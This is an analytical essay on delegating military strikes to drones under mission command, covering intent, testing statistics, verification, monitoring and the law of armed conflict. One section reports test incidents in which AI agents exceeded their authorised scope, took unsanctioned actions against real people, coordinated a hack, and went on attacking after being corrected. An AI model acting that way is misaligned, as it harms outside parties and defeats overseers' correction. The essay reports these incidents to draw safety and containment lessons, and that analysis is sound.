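Armies dealt with slow messages long before radio jamming. In 1905, US Army regulations advised commanders to stress the aim and leave the means open, rather than give detailed instructions, when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's doctrine on command, reproduces this advice as an early description of what the Army now calls mission command.

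Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. The reasoning is that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in battle, and that subordinates often understand the situation better. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which subordinates use to adapt when the plan no longer fits. From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022) quotes the Army's definition, under which subordinates should be able to reach that result "without further orders". Their freedom has limits, which in the Prussian version of the idea were the goal, resources and time frame the commander set. Subordinates adapted within these, even if that meant departing from earlier guidance.

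Mission command relies on several things that people bring to an order and machines mostly lack, so a drone isn't equivalent to a better-informed human subordinate just because its camera shows more than its operator's screen.

### What an order leaves out

The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists seven principles of mission command, including competence, trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to destroy a launcher. After a year of training with him, she knows that he cares more about the port within the launcher's range than about destroying a vehicle. She also knows that he would call off the attack if a school bus pulled up, even though he never said so.

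A drone's software has also been trained, and every drone with the same software will respond alike, whereas lieutenants differ. But the commander took no part in that training and may know little about it. Software built on a language model may also infer unstated aims quite well from a written order, but it is hard for the commander to know beforehand whether it has inferred them correctly. A captain can ask a lieutenant to explain her plan. Designers could give the commander a similar check by showing what the drone would do in a dozen variations of the scene, though this would reveal misunderstandings only in the variations somebody thought to include.

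The lieutenant also has to answer for her decision, which gives her a reason to be careful. In return, under the doctrine, commanders should accept risk on behalf of subordinates who are trying to carry out their intent. RUSI observes that trust between people and today's AI appears to be one-way, because the machine does not assess the human's performance. A commander who delegates to a drone accepts the risk without a subordinate to share it.

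Mission command is already hard to practice between people. General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said that many soldiers found it "confusing or insincere" because practice differed from the principle. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, which treats the 2019 doctrine as current, argues that AI can condense battlefield information while leaving frontline commanders their autonomy. That might help, but condensing a report can also remove its uncertainty, as happened when the analyst's "probable launcher" was shortened to "launcher."

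### Nelson at Copenhagen

A famous case of a subordinate overruling a distant commander took place on 2 April 1801, when a British fleet attacked a line of Danish ships moored off Copenhagen. Admiral Sir Hyde Parker gave Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson twelve ships of the line and stayed with the rest several miles away, where he had a poor view and the wind stopped him from joining in quickly. Three of Nelson's ships ran aground. After about three hours, with the Danes still firing, Parker signalled the fleet to discontinue the action. Nelson acknowledged the signal, kept his own signal for close action flying and fought on. Danish fire soon slackened, and he offered a truce. Some historians doubt the story that he put a telescope to his blind eye and claimed not to see Parker's signal.

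They also disagree about whether Parker meant the signal as an order. Robert Southey's 1813 biography of Nelson has Parker say that Nelson would ignore the signal if he could keep fighting, and could retreat without blame if he couldn't. Parker's chaplain, Alexander Scott, recalled that the two admirals had agreed in advance that such a signal would leave the choice to Nelson. But Parker addressed the signal to the whole fleet, and the signal book gave it no optional meaning. Captain Edward Riou, whose frigates were fighting a powerful shore battery, took it as an order and withdrew, and was killed by a shot as his ship turned away. The accounts that favour Parker also appeared after Nelson had won, when there was good reason to make the signal look harmless.

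If Scott was right, the same flags meant "decide for yourself" to Nelson and "withdraw" to Riou, because only Nelson knew of the arrangement. A designer can avoid this by giving the operator two separate commands, one that recalls the drone and one that lets it abandon the strike if conditions are bad.

Copenhagen is good evidence that a commander with a poor view can misjudge a fight, and that someone closer may know better. Nelson, who was closer to the Danish guns than Parker, could see that withdrawing would take damaged ships through shallow water under fire from the shore battery. Two of them, including his flagship, ran aground when they moved off after the truce. But being closer did not improve his knowledge of the wider war. Britain had attacked to break up an alliance led by Tsar Paul of Russia, and neither admiral knew that conspirators had murdered the Tsar ten days earlier.

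Nelson's case is a poor argument for letting a drone ignore a recall. He continued an attack after a signal to stop, which is the one kind of disobedience that a one-way veto rules out. People also remember his decision favorably because he won, whereas they would cite a subordinate who ignored a recall and lost the squadron as a reason for officers to obey.

### From an intent to instructions

Suppose the commander's intent at the farm track is to keep the launcher from firing on the port until an evacuation by sea ends at 18:00, without harming the people who live nearby. The lieutenant could achieve that by destroying the launcher, blocking its way out or frightening off its crew. Software for a strike drone needs something more like this:

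| Part of the order | Instruction to the drone |
|---|---|
| Task | Destroy the launcher reported beside the farm track |
| Permitted area | Within 1 kilometre of the reported position, but not in the village |
| Time limit | Permission to strike ends at 18:00, or after 10 minutes without contact |
| Facts that must still hold | The camera shows a launcher, with nobody except its crew within 100 metres |
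| Stop conditions | A recall, a protected symbol, or a camera or navigation fault |
| When to ask | The vehicle is covered, the order does not mention the people beside it, or the launcher is outside the area |

When the drone finds a tarpaulin and a dozen people with boxes, two of the conditions for asking the operator are met, so it circles and sends an image. It can still choose its own route, height and viewing angle, though a lieutenant would have much more freedom. Most of the detail in the drone's orders concerns what it may not do. The 1905 regulation warned against a different kind of detail, about how to carry out the task, which is the first part of an order to go wrong when circumstances change.

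Setting the limits involves choices that only the commander can make. If the permitted area has a radius of 1 kilometre, a launcher that left half an hour ago could be well outside it. Raising the radius to 20 kilometres to cover the launcher would make the area 400 times as large. If there were one lorry per square kilometre and the software mistook 1 lorry in 100 for a launcher (illustrative figures), a drone would have about a 3 per cent chance of a false identification when searching the whole of the smaller area, and would make about a dozen false identifications when searching the whole of the larger one.

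The condition about people is hard to word. The commander means "nobody except its crew", but a camera can't reliably tell a crew from villagers. "Nobody at all" is easier to check but would prevent nearly every strike on a launcher about to fire, because its crew is usually working beside it. A limit of six people would let the drone fire on a family of five.

A list of instructions cannot capture all of the commander's intent. If the last ship leaves early, at 16:00, the strike loses its purpose, but these instructions don't cover ships. The commander could add a line about the evacuation, but tomorrow some other relevant fact will be missing. No one can decide in advance how much harm to civilians protecting the port would justify, because that depends on who is present, what else could stop the launcher and how many people are still waiting for a ship. An instruction to "ask about anything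 unusual" depends on the designer's idea of what is unusual, and software that has no category for surrender may classify a man waving a shirt as an ordinary pedestrian. For anything the list omits, the commander has to rely on a recall order reaching the machine, or on permission that lapses when contact is lost.

### Can a machine learn a commander's priorities?

A commander might delegate more readily to a machine that makes the choices he or she would have made. DARPA's In the Moment programme aims to find out whether this is so for decisions on which trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer. DARPA (2022) planned for the programme to last three and a half years and to produce a score for how closely an algorithm's decisions match a human's, which would predict how far the human trusts the algorithm. The programme began with medical triage, the choice of whom to treat first.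 DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop* (2023) describes a plan to start with small military units and go on to mass casualties.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues list four attributes on which medics differ: how far a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened, favours patients from the medic's own unit, protects himself or herself, and searches for more casualties instead of treating those already found. The researchers estimate a medic's attributes from answers to invented dilemmas. In the dataset behind *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), for example, each possible answer is labelled high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion.

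*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, explains how the company's algorithm then chooses. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the person's own score. Suppose the attribute is loyalty to one's unit, and treating a comrade first rates 0.9 while treating a stranger first rates 0.1. The algorithm picks the comrade for a medic who scores 0.8, which is closer to 0.9, and the stranger for a medic who scores 0.3, which is closer to 0.1.

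People tend to trust an AI more when its decisions match their own. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, showed 263 civilians without medical training an AI's triage decisions. When these matched a participant's own, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations seemed to strengthen trust among people who already agreed with the AI, but did little to create it among the others. McVay and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and found that a closer match also predicted more trust. The correlation was weak, at about 0.22, which corresponds to roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the staff's trust ratings.

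It is less clear whether people then delegated more. The medical staff chose an algorithm matched to them over an unmatched one in 85 per cent of choices. But they had to pick one of the two, so the figure does not show how many would rather have made the decision themselves. Kitware's two accounts of the programme do not keep preference and delegation separate. One describes the goal of the second phase as raising the preference for matched over unmatched algorithms from 60 to 85 per cent. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the same figures as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a far bigger achievement.

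In a British trial in October 2025, participants read answers from a "medic", decided whether to delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. This kept their attitudes to machines out of the decision. Dstl gave no results when it described the trial in March 2026.

People often refuse to delegate to an AI when they are free to do so. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. One matched each participant's values in both its decisions and its reasons, and the other two matched in only one of these. For new tasks, participants rejected all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when they only wanted advice, and 38 per cent when the adviser would act for them. Sharing a participant's values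 was therefore not always enough for an adviser to be allowed to act. The tasks were hypothetical and nobody's life was at risk, so the percentages may not carry over to medics.

A remote commander needs more than a machine that shares their priorities. As far as the published accounts of In the Moment show, the person and the algorithm judged the same described scene, and nobody tested what happens when one of them has false information. A drone with exactly the commander's priorities would strike the farm track if its data wrongly showed a launcher and no people, just as the commander would have. A closer match in priorities might make this worse by raising the commander's trust in a machine whose information is no better.

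### Before the drone leaves

Several of the commander's options need no advance in AI. The easiest is to recheck the facts that go out of date fastest, and to do so last. In the earlier example, "nobody within 100 metres" had a 40 per cent chance of becoming false in each five minutes. If a check finds nobody there five minutes before the missile lands, there is a 60 per cent chance that the area will still be clear when it lands. If the check is made one minute before, the chance is 90 per cent. When confirming the launcher and the map takes five minutes, it is therefore better to do that before checking for people than after.

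A second source is worth waiting for only if it is independent of the first. Suppose the first report makes it 80 per cent likely that the vehicle is a launcher. With the payoffs from the off-switch example (+10 for a good strike, −20 for a bad one), striking at once is worth 4 on average. Another analyst, also right 80 per cent of the time, can examine a separate image in ten minutes, by which time a real launcher has a 19 per cent chance of having left. If the drone strikes only when both analysts agree and the vehicle is still there, the average is

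0.8 × 0.8 × 0.81 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 ≈ 4.4,

which is slightly better than striking at once. If the second report merely repeats the first, it always agrees, and the average falls to 0.8 × 0.81 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 ≈ 2.5. The commander has given the launcher ten minutes to escape and learned nothing.

A soldier on the ridge above the farm can also see under the trees, ask a neighbour who lives there and reach the drone by a short-range radio that is harder to jam. But being there puts the soldier in danger, and people nearby can still make mistakes. Ramos and his snipers were close to their target when they fired on their own men. The commander might do better to ask the soldier "what is parked there?" than "can you see the launcher?", which suggests the answer.

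The choice of mission matters at least as much as the quality of the information. If the launcher has to leave the trees before it can fire, the drone could blow a hole in the empty track instead, which a road crew can fill the next day. Let that be worth +6 if the vehicle is a launcher and −1 if it is a lorry:

| Chance that the vehicle is a launcher | Strike the vehicle | Block the track |
|---|---|---|
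| 50% | −5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 5.7 |

Striking is better only when the commander is more than about 83 per cent sure, but blocking the track is worthwhile even at 50 per cent because a mistake is easy to correct. The same reasoning favours using drones to follow vehicles, carry supplies or look for mines before using them to kill people based on a doubtful report.

If there is no reversible option, the commander can decline to use the machine. With these payoffs, doing nothing is better than striking whenever the chance of a launcher is below two in three. But a commander who keeps the drone on the ground may call in artillery or a crewed aircraft instead, and the crew over Kunduz had a worse picture than many drones would have had. Declining makes sense when the commander would instead wait or use a weapon whose operators have better information.

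### Speed, and one mistake many times over

All these checks take time, and some officers argue that commanders will have less and less of it. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis defence system could have fired by itself, but the captain had set it to require an operator's permission, and the crew had less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues that policies requiring human judgement are based on outdated assumptions about the time available, and that machines could improve both self-defence and compliance with the laws of war if people can learn to trust them. Smith and colleagues also see an urgent need for machines that decide alone when human oversight would take too long.

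This argument is very strong for incoming missiles over open sea, because no operator can verify anything in five seconds and waiting may mean losing the ship. But the urgency does not make the machine's information any better, and the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003 were also defending against missiles. The argument is much weaker for a parked launcher, where the commander has minutes. At Minab, the rush came partly from how many targets American planners had chosen to strike on the first day, rather than from any incoming missile.

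Speed also allows one person to direct more weapons. Dstl (2026) reports that in a trial in Texas, a single operator controlled several sensors, uncrewed vehicles and ground-launched missiles. The operator used Assured Intent Messaging, a new standard for short digital instructions that can travel over weak links. A common format reduces errors when one system translates another's data, but it would transmit a wrong target just as reliably as a right one.

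Suppose 20 crews each identify a target themselves, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. On average one strike goes wrong. There is a 64 per cent chance of at least one mistake, but almost no chance that all 20 crews are wrong. Now suppose 20 drones all act on one database entry that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The average is still one wrong strike, but there is a 95 per cent chance of none and a 5 per cent chance of 20. Anyone who looked only at the average, or at a few months of good results, would see no reason to prefer the crews.

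People can also share a false premise, as the staff who approved the strike on Minab did, but they do not all respond to it in the same way. At Copenhagen the same signal went to the whole fleet, and Riou withdrew while Nelson fought on. Twenty drones with the same software would all have withdrawn or all have fought on, depending on what their designer had chosen.

A commander can keep some of the speed and limit the damage by sending one drone first and checking the result before releasing the other 19. If the shared entry is wrong, this prevents 19 mistaken strikes. With a 5 per cent chance that the entry is wrong and a loss of 20 per mistaken strike, the check avoids an average loss of 19. If the entry is right and the check takes five minutes, about 10 per cent of the remaining 19 launchers will leave. At a loss of 10 per launcher, the average loss is 0.95 × 1.9 × 10, or about 18, so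 the two plans are almost equal on average. If the first explosion warns the other crews and 30 per cent of them drive off, releasing every drone at once looks better on average, though it keeps the 5 per cent chance of 20 mistaken strikes.

Checking the shared premise before any drone leaves avoids that dilemma. An analyst who spends ten minutes tracing the entry back to its original photograph protects 20 strikes instead of one, so shared premises deserve more checking as delegation widens. The analyst can also do this the day before, when nobody is short of time.

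## Can testing show in advance that the machine deserves trust?

An analyst can make an order more reliable by tracing a database entry back to its photograph, but this doesn't make the drone that carries out the order more reliable. Evidence about the drone's reliability has to come largely from tests. A distant operator needs more of this evidence than a nearby one because they have fewer chances to correct the drone in use.

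Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake on 1 flight in 100 (illustrative numbers again). An operator who sees the scene well and can stop the drone at once might catch nine in ten of these mistakes, so that only 1 flight in 1,000 goes wrong. If the operator catches only half of them because the link is slow, 1 flight in 200 goes wrong. With no link, 1 in 100 does. To be as safe without a link as with a good one, the software has to make dangerous mistakes a tenth as often, and somebody has to show before take-off that it does.

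### Three thousand clean trials

If a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A drone with 300 clean trials may therefore still fail as often as once in 100 flights, and bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. The documentation for reliability, a software library for engineers, gives the exact number as 2,995. If the drone fails once during the tests, the same bound takes about 4,700 trials.

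The 95 per cent means that a drone which fails once in 1,000 flights has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. It is not the probability that the drone is good enough. If 20 manufacturers each submit a drone like that, on average one will pass by luck. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 also isn't low for a weapon in mass use. At the roughly 200,000 strikes Ukraine counted in June 2026, it would mean about 200 dangerous mistakes a month.

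Military testers often accept less certainty. STAT T&E COE (2013), a report from an American military centre for test design, describes an invented programme called Snapdragon, whose drone must average at least 100 hours between failures. Its testers use the "three times rule", flying for 300 hours and allowing one failure, which gives 80 per cent confidence. A drone that averages exactly 100 hours has about a 20 per cent chance of passing, while one that averages 200 hours still has about a 44 per cent chance of failing. Breakdowns are also easy to notice, but a drone that mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher keeps flying normally, so that hour would count as a success in a log of breakdowns.

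### Why a clean record goes out of date

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. Weapons tests can easily fail to meet both conditions.

Suppose testers run 3,000 trials by making 100 passes over each of 30 farms. The software will probably read a given barn the same way on every pass, whether correctly or not, so the other 99 passes add little. In the worst case, the testers have the equivalent of 30 trials, and the bound is 1 in 10.

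The trials also have to include the danger that worries the commander. If there are people near the vehicle in a tenth of the 3,000 trials, a clean record in those 300 shows only that the drone fails to notice people less than once in 100 times. If there is smoke in a tenth of those 300, a clean record in the 30 smoky trials again shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10. Testers who fly only in clear air learn nothing about how the drone performs in smoke. A drone that fails once in 1,000 flights in clear air and once in 10 in smoke will fail about once in 50 flights overall if a fifth of them are smoky.

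A software update restarts the count of trials unless engineers can show that it left the relevant part unchanged. A test range that runs 200 trials a week needs 15 weeks to run 3,000. If the supplier updates the software every four weeks, no version gets more than 800 trials, and the bound never falls below about 1 in 270. Testers can repeat the old trials on each new version, which will catch old mistakes that return. But an update that enables the software to recognise tarpaulins might also make it misread hay bales, and the old trials may not include any hay bales.

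An enemy who adapts weakens the inference more than smoke or updates do. If 1 in 10,000 ways of covering a launcher makes the software label it a lorry, 3,000 trials with random coverings have only a 26 per cent chance of including one. A launcher crew that discovers the trick will use it every time, and the failure rate in use will jump from almost nothing to almost 100 per cent. Testers can pay people to play the enemy and look for such tricks. This search produces a list of weaknesses to fix but doesn't measure the failure rate. If it finds nothing, that shows only that the drone resisted those people with the time and equipment they had.

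### Tests with faulty orders

In a simple weapons test, the testers put a target at the coordinates in the order and see whether the weapon hits it. For a remote operator's drone, they also need to make the order wrong on purpose and record whether the drone acts, waits, asks or refuses:

| Fault in the test | What the testers do | Response they want |
|---|---|---|
| Stale order | Photograph a launcher, then replace it with a lorry | Ask, or refuse if the link is down |
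| False coordinates | Give the position of a building 300 metres from the target | Ask, and send an image of the building |
| Missing context | Put a dozen heated dummies beside the launcher and leave people out of the order | Ask, and wait for the answer |
| Cut link | Cut the link at different points in the flight, and sometimes cancel the order afterwards | Act only until permission lapses |
| Spoofed position | Shift the satellite-navigation signal by half a kilometre, but leave the inertial sensors alone | Refuse until the two positions agree |
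| None | Give a correct order | Act |

The last row is essential because a drone that refused every order would never make a dangerous mistake in the other rows. In a test with 100 faulty orders and 100 correct ones, a drone that always refuses and a drone that always obeys would each act correctly in 100 of the 200 cases. Testers should therefore report the results for faulty and correct orders separately.

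Testers can learn more from pairs of nearly identical trials. For example, twelve dummies stand beside the launcher in both trials, but one order says "launcher" and the other says "launcher, crew of about twelve". A drone that asks the operator to confirm both orders is reacting to the people rather than to a mismatch between the order and the scene, and its unnecessary questions will soon annoy its operators.

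In the trials that cut the drone's link to its operator, testers should judge the drone by whether it followed its instructions, not by the outcome, because a drone that breaks its instructions can still get a good result by luck. If its permission to strike lapses after 24 minutes and it strikes at 40 minutes, it has failed, even if the commander never cancelled the order.

Having the drone query faulty orders helps only if the operator responds well. The tests therefore need real operators on a delayed link who don't know which orders are faulty. Suppose the drone queries 95 of the 100 faulty orders, and the operators tell it to go ahead in 40 of those cases. Together with the 5 orders it didn't query, 45 faulty strikes go ahead, even though the drone's own score is high.

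Faults can also occur together. Five faults that are each present or absent make 32 combinations, and four levels of visibility raise that to 128. Running 3,000 trials of each would take 384,000 flights. No test range could host that many, so most of the trials have to be simulated.

### Simulation, proof and a simpler backup

In a simulation, testers know where every villager is, so they can count the ones the drone misses. They can also put a crowd next to a target without endangering anyone. But the results show how the software behaves in the simulated world. If the programmers drew smoke as an even grey haze, and real smoke drifts in thick patches, a clean record in the simulator may be very weak evidence that the drone will spot people in real smoke.

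Testers can check the simulator by flying a sample of the same cases with a real drone. If the simulator predicts 3 failures in 300 flights and the drone fails 12 times, the simulator is leaving out something important. If the numbers match, the testers can trust the simulator more for cases of that kind. But if the team never thought of tarpaulins, neither the simulation nor the flights will include them.

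Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input, a certainty that no number of successful trials can give. Suppose a drone may fire only if it is inside its permitted area, its permission has not lapsed, nobody has recalled it, its software recognises a launcher and there is nobody within 100 metres. Each of these five conditions is either true or false, which makes 32 cases. A computer can check them all and confirm that the firing logic never permits a strike in the 31 cases where at least one condition is false.

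However, the proof takes the five conditions as given. It does not show that the camera software is right when it reports nobody within 100 metres, and no one has yet exactly defined a person in terms of pixels. It also does not cover anything missing from the list, so a drone that provably never fires outside its permitted area can still fire inside it after a ceasefire.

Because the complicated software may fail, engineers can add a run-time monitor, a small program that checks the drone's behaviour during the flight and hands control to a simpler, safer controller if something looks wrong. Engineers call this a simplex architecture, and the system that pulls F-16s out of dives works similarly. On a strike drone, the monitor could check the permitted area, the time limit, the image quality and whether satellite navigation agrees with the inertial sensors. The backup controller could circle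 or fly home but would have no means of firing. Because both programs are small, engineers have a realistic chance of verifying them formally, and the proof remains valid when the supplier updates the complicated software, as long as the update cannot bypass the monitor.

A monitor can also reduce the number of trials needed. If the main software completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. If the monitor then catches all of 30 planted failures, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 10. Multiplying these limits puts the rate of uncaught failures below 1 in 1,000 after 330 trials instead of 3,000, although confidence falls to about 90 per cent because either limit could be wrong.

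The multiplication is valid only if the planted failures resemble the real ones. If the same smoke makes both programs fail, the combined failure rate could be close to 1 in 100. The monitor also has to act early enough. A munition that dives at 50 metres a second and takes two seconds to turn away must begin to turn at least 100 metres from the target, so no monitor can protect a child who runs out from the trees once the munition is closer than that.

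### AI agents that went beyond their task

Some military projects use general-purpose AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with software tools. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists agentic AI among the Pentagon uses it examined. Such agents have exceeded their authorised scope even during tests. According to the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. One model took 17 of them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the numbers are not a failure rate for AI in ordinary use, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns. For the evaluation organisation METR,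 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a separate case in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. In October, AISI published follow-up experiments on the model that had taken 17 of the 19 actions in its own exercise. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

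An agent that runs a drone's whole mission might fail like this, but software that only labels vehicles cannot, because it has no tools for contacting people and does not plan. AISI's follow-up is particularly worrying for a remote operator because the model received the correct information and carried on. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Testers of an agent-run drone should therefore send it a correction in mid-flight and score whether it stops, not whether it acknowledges the message. Two of AISI's other lessons also apply to simple weapon software. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider its permissive test conditions as models became more capable, and testers can make the same mistake when a drone's software improves. It also concludes that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits, which is a reason to keep a drone's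 firing logic in a separate program that the agent cannot change.

### Monitoring after delivery

A test record goes out of date, so someone has to keep measuring the machine in service. Suppose an update raises a drone's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and a force flies 200 missions a week. Failures will rise from about one every five weeks to two a week. The drone's own log may still show 200 successes a week, but the force should notice the change within a few weeks if someone checks afterwards what was really at each site.

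GAO examined how the Pentagon applies its responsible AI policy, which is meant to speed up the adoption of AI systems by making them safe and trustworthy. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included systems for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The other seven said someone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

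The four teams that found no risks may have safer projects than the six that found some, or they may not have looked very hard. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are a clearer problem, because a remote operator may have no other way of learning that a drone is performing worse. In fairness, the survey took place in the summer of 2025, when some projects were at an early stage. GAO also cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these answers are across the department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

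The Pentagon has few people to help these teams. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. A council where offices could discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

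Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has a point, because a drone still in testing protects nobody, and real missions provide evidence that a test range can't. But the military gets that evidence only if it records what happened and compares it with what was actually there, so monitoring becomes more important when it deploys drones sooner.

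A force in a hurry could start by sending the drone on real missions with no authority to fire. The software would record what it would have struck, while people made the actual decisions and checked the sites afterwards. At 200 missions a week, that would produce 3,000 recorded decisions in 15 weeks, under real conditions such as smoke and farmland. But the enemy would have less reason to try to fool a drone that never fires.

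## What do the rules require, and who answers for a strike made on bad information?

Once a force gives a tested drone permission to fire, the law of armed conflict limits how people may use it. The most relevant rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but its military accepts a similar duty to take feasible precautions.

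Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They may not attack if they ought to expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

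A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. At the farm track, a second look is feasible because the drone has to fly there anyway. A commander who approves the strike at 14:30 from a photograph taken at 14:00 can make the approval depend on what the drone's camera shows when it arrives. If the launcher were about to fire, there might be time for only a glance.

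The strike can still be lawful even though the image shows a dozen people. They could be the launcher's crew, whom the operator may lawfully attack, and the law permits some harm to villagers if destroying the launcher matters enough. But the Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, so the operator should suspend the strike and look again. This duty continues after launch: if a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive and the image reaches the operator 10 seconds after launch, the operator has 20 seconds to steer the missile into an empty field.

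### Apparent to whom?

Suppose instead that the link fails, so the drone's camera films the villagers but no person sees the footage. Article 57 does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent.

On a narrow reading, only what a person has noticed counts. Nobody knows about the villagers, so nobody has a duty to stop the strike. This reading fits the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that the law's duties bind people, not machines. But a force could then reduce its duties by buying drones that report less.

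A broad reading treats whatever the force's own equipment has recorded as apparent. This means a force gains nothing by staying ignorant, but it is too demanding, since a force with hundreds of drones records far more video than its staff can watch. A few dark pixels under a tree are not apparent to anybody. The broad reading is more convincing if the drone's software has already labelled those pixels as twelve people and could have stopped the strike.

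The choice between these readings may matter less than it seems, because the duty to take precautions already applies when a commander chooses which drone to send. A commander who could have sent a drone that holds fire when it detects people, but sent one that ignores them, has to justify that choice whether or not anybody saw the villagers. Article 36 of the Protocol applies even earlier, when a state is developing or buying a new weapon, and requires the state to determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

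Commanders can sometimes foresee how many accidents will happen without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose, for illustration, that a force sends out 100 drones that continue to their targets after losing contact. The link fails on 20 of the flights, and people have approached one in ten of the targets. About two drones will fire on people whom their cameras recorded but no human saw. The commander can't tell which drones will do this, but anyone with these figures can estimate how many will, so "nobody could have known" is a weak defence for the force as a whole.

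### Judging a decision by what people knew

The law judges attackers on the information available when they acted, not on what investigators discover later. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway as they retreated in 1944. The destruction was meant to hinder a Soviet pursuit, which never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this one, because the danger as he saw it at the time could have justified the destruction.

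This rule protects people who make reasonable mistakes, but not people who avoid learning the facts. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders have to decide based on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

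Better technology makes more information reasonably available. An operator who can call up a live image has less excuse for relying on an old one. If software has marked a target record as outdated, as it reportedly did for some Iranian targets before the Minab strike, that warning is also available to the commander.

Even so, the rule can leave nobody to prosecute. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong place on the map. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation, reasoning that others had given the aircrew the wrong target and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six more. After the Kunduz strike, the American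 military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, because it concluded that the crew did not mean to hit a hospital. It disciplined nobody after the Kabul strike.

### What the American directive adds

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. According to Just Security, this phrase has no formal definition, and American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version for the Pentagon, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

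Applied to the semi-autonomous drone at the farm track, the main requirements work roughly like this:

| Requirement | At the farm track |
|---|---|
| People who authorise or operate the weapon act with appropriate care and follow the law of war | The operator has to respond to the image of the people once it arrives |
| The weapon completes its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stops or asks | The drone may not follow the launcher out of the permitted area or strike after the time limit |
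| A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected | If the launcher has gone, the drone may not choose another vehicle |
| Tests show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy | The tests should include tarpaulins, dummies and jamming |

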